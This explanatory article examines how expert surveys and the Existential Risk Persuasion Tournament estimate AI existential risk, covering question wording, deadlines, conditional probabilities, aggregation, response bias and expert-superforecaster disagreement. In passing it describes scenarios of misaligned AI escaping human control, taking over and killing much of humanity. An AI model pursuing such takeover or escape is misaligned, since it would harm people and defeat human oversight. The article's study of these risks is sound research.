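# How expert surveys and forecasting tournaments put numbers on AI existential risk

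## What must be decided before the risk can be given a number

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Nothing like this has ever happened, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past cases and instead ask people for their judgement. Two of the best-known efforts are the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and practised forecasters debate their estimates. The resulting figures differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because the organisers asked different questions.

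Estimates of existential risk are degrees of belief. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the relevant probability as roughly how confident an ideally reasonable observer should be, given the evidence available now. In this sense, a cave that is in fact empty is still risky to someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

### A statement from September 2026

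In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. The Axios article *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

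Hubinger's estimate is twice the median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts surveys (the median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order), but this doesn't show that Hubinger is twice as worried as a typical AI researcher, because the two figures are for different outcomes and conditions. Hubinger's figure is the probability that every human dies within ten years. The survey question is about an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", in the wording reproduced on the web page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It has no deadline, and respondents answer it on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

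The two figures are still related. Extinction within ten years is a narrower event than an extremely bad outcome at any time, so a consistent person cannot think it more likely. If Hubinger puts the narrow event above 10%, the broad one must also be above 10%, perhaps well above. If only HLMI could cause extinction, assuming that HLMI is built would raise the figure further. Hubinger's estimate is therefore probably more than twice the median respondent's, although the latest of these surveys dates from 2023 and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

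Reporting also changed the statement. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10%" into "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the post. Hubinger also called the risk from current models low, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), so the estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet.

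Other people's figures, which newspapers often list together, refer to different outcomes again. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for extinction, next to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". Insiders call all such figures "p(doom)". Some refer to literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted. The newsletter Interconnects credited Hubinger with at least being clear. The choice of outcome matters a great deal to its author, who thinks complete extinction is too improbable to discuss but AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

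### Four outcomes and where they part

Existential risk is the widest of the terms in one respect, since it covers futures in which nobody dies. Bostrom defines it as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". That life need not be human. On a literal reading, if a civilisation of machines outlived the last human, this might not count as extinction, though it could still count as a drastic loss of potential. Survey questions usually avoid this problem by asking about humans.

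Definitions of the risk differ in how they treat a small number of survivors. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Suppose 4,000 people survive in polar stations and on remote islands. The XPT's organisers counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Hubinger's "all humans" would not cover this case, and neither would Bostrom's definition if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt everything.

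Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently and severely lose control of their future. A hard case is one in which AI systems run the economy and the governments, people live long and pleasant lives, and no human decision can ever change the arrangement. This would not be extinction, but whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's potential consists of, and reasonable people will differ. The AI Impacts surveys group severe disempowerment with extinction in some of their questions, which matters a good deal if disempowerment is much more likely than extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defends a view of that kind, arguing that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill large fractions of humanity but that literal extinction seems unlikely.

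Global catastrophe has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today. The XPT defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A billion deaths within five years would meet all three definitions, but would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

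The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third ends human history. At today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million people alive. We couldn't tell from the death toll alone whether it was an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on whether the survivors ever rebuilt.

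### Two early surveys

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The medians for "Total killed by superintelligent AI" were 10% for at least a million dead, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for human extinction. For the biggest natural pandemic they were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. Raising the threshold from a million dead to extinction therefore cut the pandemic estimate more than a thousandfold but only halved the AI estimate. Presumably many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, though medians alone cannot establish this. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt".

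Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups between November 2012 and spring 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than AI Impacts later set for the same term. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity, from "Extremely good" to "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave 18% to the last option.

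Bostrom has co-authored papers reporting both 5% and 18%, but almost everything about the question changed between them, so the higher figure does not show growing alarm.

### The other choices

It is easy to overlook the need to specify what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. The 2008 survey's AI item covered only people killed by superintelligent AI, so deaths from a plague that terrorists designed with an ordinary AI system would belong under engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people use it in war, it speeds up other dangerous technologies, or an advanced system escapes human control. A question about "AI takeover" covers only the third route, while a question about catastrophe "because of AI" could cover all three, and respondents will decide for themselves which to include if the question writer does not specify.

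A deadline can only lower an estimate, but by how much depends on when the person expects the danger. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance in each decade that humanity reaches. The chance of surviving from 2026 to 2100 is then 0.9 raised to the power 7.4, or about 46%, so the chance of extinction is about 54%. Someone else might also say 10% for the next decade but expect nearly all the danger to come in those years, so their figure for 2100 would be barely above 10%. There is no general rule for converting an estimate from one deadline to another. This is one reason Hadshar warns against directly comparing the XPT's forecasts for 2100 with the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, which covers the wider outcome of existential catastrophe and runs to 2120.

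Then there is the condition. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. If D is the disaster and H the arrival of HLMI, the conditional probability is P(D | H), and the overall probability is

P(D) = P(D | H) × P(H) + P(D | not H) × P(not H).

The second term covers disasters from lesser AI systems. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, seven people said the chance of HLMI existing would never reach 50%. They still had to assume it would exist when answering the question about its effects, so their doubts could not lower the 18%.

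Some estimates multiply the probabilities of several conditions. Hadshar cites one by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith for the period to 2070: a 65% chance that the relevant kind of powerful AI becomes feasible, 80% that strong incentives to deploy it follow, 40% that safe versions prove much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65% that some deployed systems then seek power in damaging ways. The product is about 14%. This is the probability of something like a trillion dollars of damage, but it appears in a table beside forecasts that a tenth of humanity will die.

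Who is asked can matter as much as how the questions are worded. Müller and Bostrom put identical questions to four groups, and the average for existential catastrophe was 24% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among highly cited AI authors and 6% in a Greek professional association. The conference groups knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted the events, and they replied at much higher rates, supplying 115 of the 170 responses. If the four groups had been weighted equally, the overall average would have been 14%.

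The answer format limits what respondents can express. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the views of 67 computer scientists on a machine "takeover". About half chose "negligible" and most of the others chose "substantial", and such answers can't be averaged. Müller and Bostrom's own survey offered whole percentages, so a person who thought the risk was one in a thousand had to enter either 0% or 1%.

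A very small risk estimate should allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument that AI cannot kill everyone, but would put the risk at 20% if the argument failed. Bostrom's reasoning about fallible risk assessments implies that this person's estimate should be at least 0.2%, however small the risk would be if the argument were right.

Finally, someone has to choose how to combine the answers into one number. If five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. If the highest answer were 99% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise to 23%. Sandberg and Bostrom reported medians, while the 18% from Müller and Bostrom is a mean, which is another reason that comparison fails.

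### One set of beliefs, four answers

Suppose someone gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, a 10% chance of leading to extinction or disempowerment. Half of that risk falls before 2100, and a third of it is extinction rather than disempowerment.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If HLMI arrives, how likely is extinction or disempowerment? | stated directly | 10% |
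| How likely is extinction or disempowerment from HLMI at any time? | 80% × 10% | 8% |
| How likely is it before 2100? | 8% × ½ | 4% |
| How likely is literal extinction from HLMI before 2100? | 4% × ⅓ | about 1.3% |

The example assumes that extinction makes up a third of the risk both before and after 2100, and it leaves out disasters from AI that falls short of HLMI. Under these assumptions, all four answers are correct, even though the first is seven and a half times the last. If one group had given the 10% and another the 1.3%, they would have seemed to disagree seriously.

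Converting published figures into answers to a common question is harder, because multiplying two group medians does not necessarily give the median of the individual estimates. For example, three people might give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving and, in the same order, put the risk if it arrives at 10%, 2% and 40%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But the three people's overall estimates are 1%, 1% and 36%, with a median of 1%. To find the group's unconditional median, an analyst has to multiply each respondent's two answers first, which is possible only if the survey asked the same people both questions.

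## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts median of 5% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents publish at leading AI venues, and few specialise in risk or forecasting. AI Impacts had not released the 2024 results by mid-2026.

### Invitations, payment and random assignment

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors, because another survey was using the other half, and 738 people (17%) responded. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler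 and colleagues, is the main account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

The 2023 respondents could claim $50, or an equivalent charitable donation, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Grace's team first tested the payment by offering it to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

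The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. But it also included some of the organisers' names and links to past surveys, so recipients could have found out more.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. But nearly everyone in 2023 answered two questions about the worst outcomes. One was the question AI Impacts has used since 2016, which 2,704 people answered. For the other, 2,637 people each answered one of three more explicit questions.

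### The original question

Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then judge its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". They divide 100% probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom's question had much the same structure.

The question gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so one respondent may have counted only extinction, while another may have included a permanent world dictatorship or a war that kills half of humanity. The question has no deadline, so a disaster in 2500 would count. It also specifies no cause beyond HLMI, so both a government's deliberate misuse of the technology and a loss of control would count. A disaster caused by AI that falls short of HLMI would not count.

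The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though opinion shifted between the last two surveys. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 median would have been 10% if another two or three people in every hundred had given that answer. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The median respondent was in the 20% group, where most people presumably wrote exactly 5%, so a fairly large shift in opinion could leave the median unchanged.

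The mean may have fallen because the two samples differed, rather than because researchers became less worried. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. The venues added in 2023 are a less likely explanation, since Grace and colleagues found that that year's respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

Individual answers varied widely. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that one in ten respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Although many respondents saw a real chance of disaster,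 55% of the 671 asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### The explicit questions

In 2022 Grace's team added two questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in one and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the other, the control question. For 2023 the team added a version of the future-advances question with the deadline "within the next 100 years". None of these questions was conditional on HLMI existing.

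| Question | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) | 38% |
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) | 51% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) | 41% |

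The control question has the highest median, which seems illogical because it describes a narrower event than the question about future AI advances. If humans lose control of an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, future AI advances have caused human extinction. But nobody answered both questions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent.

The medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups. In the control group, 51% of people gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median was 10%. In the future-advances group, 47% did, so the median dropped to the next popular round number, 5%.

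Chance in the random assignment probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the means also differed, by 3.2 percentage points in 2023. Grace and colleagues reported standard deviations of 23 and 26 points that year, so the standard error of the difference between the means is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. The 2022 groups differed in the same direction. Naming loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some people may also have misread the question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI.

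The 100-year deadline lowered the mean only slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents apparently expected most of the danger to come within a century, which fits their combined forecast of a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, yet answers to the future-advances and control questions hardly changed.

The higher means on the explicit questions are a larger puzzle. In 2023, when almost everyone answered both kinds of question, the average was about 17% across the three explicit questions but 9% for the extremely bad outcome, even though the original question assumed HLMI and seemingly covered a wider range of disasters. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the original answers. Some people may also have been thinking of AI short of HLMI when they answered the explicit questions, or may not have regarded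 disempowerment as extremely bad. Grace and colleagues suggested, from the similar answers to the two kinds of question, that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or severe disempowerment, though the medians support this better than the means do.

### How to report the results

Grace's team reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The range covers the four questions in the table. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of the chance of disaster. The paper at one point describes these respondents as giving more than 10%, but the count includes the probably large number who answered exactly 10%.

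It is also wrong to say that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction." Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 4% chance of leaving humans alive but permanently powerless would answer 5% to the future-advances question. The original question doesn't support the claim either, because its worst category is vaguer. It would be correct to say that at least half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or comparably severe disempowerment at 5% or more.

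The researchers' answers to the future-advances question varied a good deal. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points, consistent with a range of about 1% to 20%.

### Criticisms and Grace's replies

Critics in Scientific American and elsewhere have argued that the surveys make researchers look more worried than they are. In October 2025, Grace replied to the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

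In the 2023 survey, each explicit extinction question got few answers because Grace's team divided the respondents among three versions, not because most people skipped them, as one objection holds. On average, 96% of people answered each ordinary question they saw, and 95% reached the end. Grace also considered a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents dropped out early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the explicit question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

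The defence is weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of the respondents did not finish and only 311 of the 738 answered an explicit question. But the 2023 survey had far fewer dropouts and the same medians on both repeated questions, so the dropouts probably did not distort the 2022 medians much.

Non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not, is harder to rule out. In 2023, 15% of the people Grace's team reached answered. Grace called that rate typical or high for a survey of this kind, citing an analysis that would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and a recent survey of AI researchers with a 4% response rate. This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased.

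The median is fairly sensitive to non-response bias. On the original question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If 52% of the non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone would be below 5%, and a difference of ten percentage points between the groups isn't an extreme assumption. Bringing the median down to a tiny fraction of a percent would presumably take a far larger difference.

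To check for bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but seniority made little difference to opinions. Of these researchers, 59% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents with a first degree from Asia had a median of 10% on the explicit questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so under-representing them would, if anything, make the overall estimate too low. These comparisons are reassuring about demographic bias, but Grace and colleagues couldn't tell from public records whether the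 non-respondents were less worried about AI.

Critics also suspected that the organisers' affiliations attracted people who already worried about AI risk. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of recipients responded to each combination of logos. Grace conceded that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation also varied. She also wrote that there was little reason to please the funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because money for such work was easy to find. She added that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias for a funder's sake.

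It is very unlikely that respondents who were already deeply worried about AI produced the 5% median on the explicit questions. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The example given for "very little" was being unable to remember thinking about the subject, and "a little" was for people who had discussed it a few times. Respondents who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%. Only about 10% of all respondents chose "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety.

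They are less informative about committed sceptics. A researcher who finds the whole subject silly might refuse to take part, and no analysis of the participants would reveal this. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people used it. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI progress. This shows that the attitude exists, but 12 volunteers out of tens of thousands can't establish how common it is. Grace suggested a better test, which is to pay some invitees much more than $50 and measure whether their answers differ.

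Grace also conceded other limits. Nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. Grace saw some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, since several people's written comments mentioned other disasters. The forecasts are inconsistent too. Respondents randomly assigned to give a probability for each of several fixed years put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, while those assigned to give a year for each of several fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. An experiment with "1 in X" answers among the general public suggests that answers to the risk questions may also depend on the format.

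Grace considers the surveys still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Refuting that claim takes much weaker evidence than establishing the exact figure of 5%. Even if every non-respondent in 2023 had put the risk at zero, more than a thousand published AI researchers would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

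### Other surveys of AI researchers

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues produced a lower figure. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. Grace and colleagues reported in their comparison that the median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. The median for the extremely good outcome was 20%, the same as in the 2016 ESPAI.

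Researchers' opinions may have dipped between 2016 and 2022, but the difference more likely reflects who replied or small differences between the questionnaires. When so many answers are low round numbers, a modest change in the sample can move the median from 5% to 2%. The 2019 result is therefore a reason to treat 5% as approximate. It gives little support to the view that researchers consider the risk negligible, since at least half of the respondents still gave 2% or more.

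The 2024 ESPAI should provide a better comparison, because Grace has kept the questions almost identical from year to year. In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon", and it still did in June 2026.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This policy preference can't be converted into a probability of extinction. A person might want a slowdown because of job losses or misinformation, or because even a 1% chance of extinction seems too high.

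The 2023 ESPAI included a roughly similar question about which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution since then, but the 2023 question had no option for stopping development altogether, and the two surveys may have reached quite different researchers.

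## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the gap between experts and superforecasters

The researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey spent about 16 minutes on it and never had to defend their figures. XPT participants had four months, argued with people who disagreed with them, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, so the final forecasts were made just before ChatGPT's release.

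The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar swaps the two figures, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so 80 can't be their total.) Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. The institute called specialists in the risk being forecast "domain experts", and only about 30 people counted as domain experts on AI.

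### Stages and scoring

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team (Clancy, 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). In the fourth, teams looked at one another's forecasts. People could revise their figures at every stage. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, estimated that participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

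The XPT scored questions due to resolve by 2030 in the ordinary way, by comparing forecasts with what happens. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, let alone extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that standard tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closest predictions got the highest scores. Someone who believed the risk was 5%, but expected a median of 0.5% from superforecasters and 4% from experts, would enter all three numbers and be scored on the last two. The hope is that predicting the considered view of a capable group requires careful thought about the question itself. The institute also offered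 bonuses to people who combined accurate reciprocal predictions with persuasive written arguments.

In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a superforecaster who took part worried that scoring people on how well they predicted others' medians encouraged groupthink. Participants entered their own forecasts separately, so they should have had little reason to distort them, but the method does reward knowing what others think. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

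### The forecasts

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. An event counted as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, measured against the population at the start of that period. Neither definition covers disempowerment.

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
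|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts for disasters from any cause by 2100. Superforecasters put extinction at 1% and catastrophe at 9%, while experts put them at 6% and 20%. People sometimes confuse these figures with the ones for AI alone. Karger himself, at one point in the interview, gave the any-cause extinction medians of 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

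The experts' estimate for extinction is about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so the two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. Both thought that an AI catastrophe would usually leave survivors. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that experts gave a catastrophe about a one in four chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters a little under one in five. Several teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people in very remote places. Others replied that an AI would have many possible means, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

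Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Although the superforecasters' estimates for AI were low, both they and the experts gave it the largest share when Hadshar and the institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

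### Why the experts gave higher figures

Both groups answered the same questions under the same definitions, so wording alone can't explain the gap. The definitions were detailed but still left some ambiguity. One superforecaster raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by non-human causes from 0.01% to 2% after the organisers confirmed that an alien invasion would count.

The experts were probably more worried than a random group of specialists would have been. The organisers recruited partly through the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger. In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked people interested in joining for their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared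 with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas.

Familiarity with the arguments seems to matter too. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because the arguments are convincing, or because only people who were already worried read them. Such selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the much larger AI Impacts samples, which included few specialists in risk, had medians of 5% or more. Those medians were for a wider outcome, though, and most versions of the question had no deadline.

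Experts' higher estimates for AI may partly reflect a tendency to give higher numbers for every risk, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear and biological risks. But on extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids, the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 0.004%. Karger took this as a sign that the disagreement over AI had a more specific cause. Millions of years of evidence can be used to calculate a base rate for asteroid strikes, meaning how often they have happened before. AI has no such record, so participants had to decide what to use instead. According to the superforecaster's account, many sceptics remembered decades of disappointed hopes for AI, and technologies such as the internet that had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. Someone who starts from that history needs much more persuading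 that this time will be different than someone who starts from a model of what a highly capable AI might do.

The groups also disagreed about AI progress, though much more about its consequences than its timing. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

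A survey after the tournament helps test how much the disagreement depends on when people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), here roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour. It asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without the assumption. The domain experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Hadshar reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the AI risk, but the new question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" and did not specify AI as the cause. The new medians match the two groups' medians in the main tournament for extinction from any cause, so much of the apparent increase may come from the change of question. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. If expectations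 about AGI's arrival were the main source of the disagreement, assuming the same date should have brought the groups closer together than that.

### Why months of debate changed few minds

Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one described team-mates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the argument was no longer fresh. Another had wanted video calls and doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed well in written comment threads. The superforecaster wrote that attention was spread thinly over 59 questions and that most of the useful discussion was over after a couple of weeks. The superforecaster also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although each participant saw only a small part of the tournament.

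Participants did change their forecasts on some questions. During the persuasion stages, the domain experts' forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run fell from $10 billion to $180 million. It is not clear that this made the forecast more accurate. For 2030, the participants most worried about AI finally forecast $156 million and the sceptics $100 million, but the 2023 account that reports these figures already cites an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model that Anthropic was planning. On AI risk itself, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters moved slightly closer together, even though the superforecasters became more sceptical during the debate. Superforecasters were also more persistent and outnumbered the domain experts on most questions, which may have put mild pressure on the experts to lower their figures.

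Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that supported their existing views. Perfectly rational people who shared their best evidence for four months should have moved towards each other. People seeking confirmation would not, especially on questions where nobody will prove them wrong for decades. Karger and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

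This is suggestive, but someone who correctly expected AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Misjudging other people's opinions is also a different mistake from misjudging the risk. The same problem affects the institute's finding that participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five domain experts. Hadshar notes that some evidence links reciprocal scores to short-range accuracy, but not enough to tell whether they predict accuracy over many decades.

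### The sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute ran another, smaller project on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

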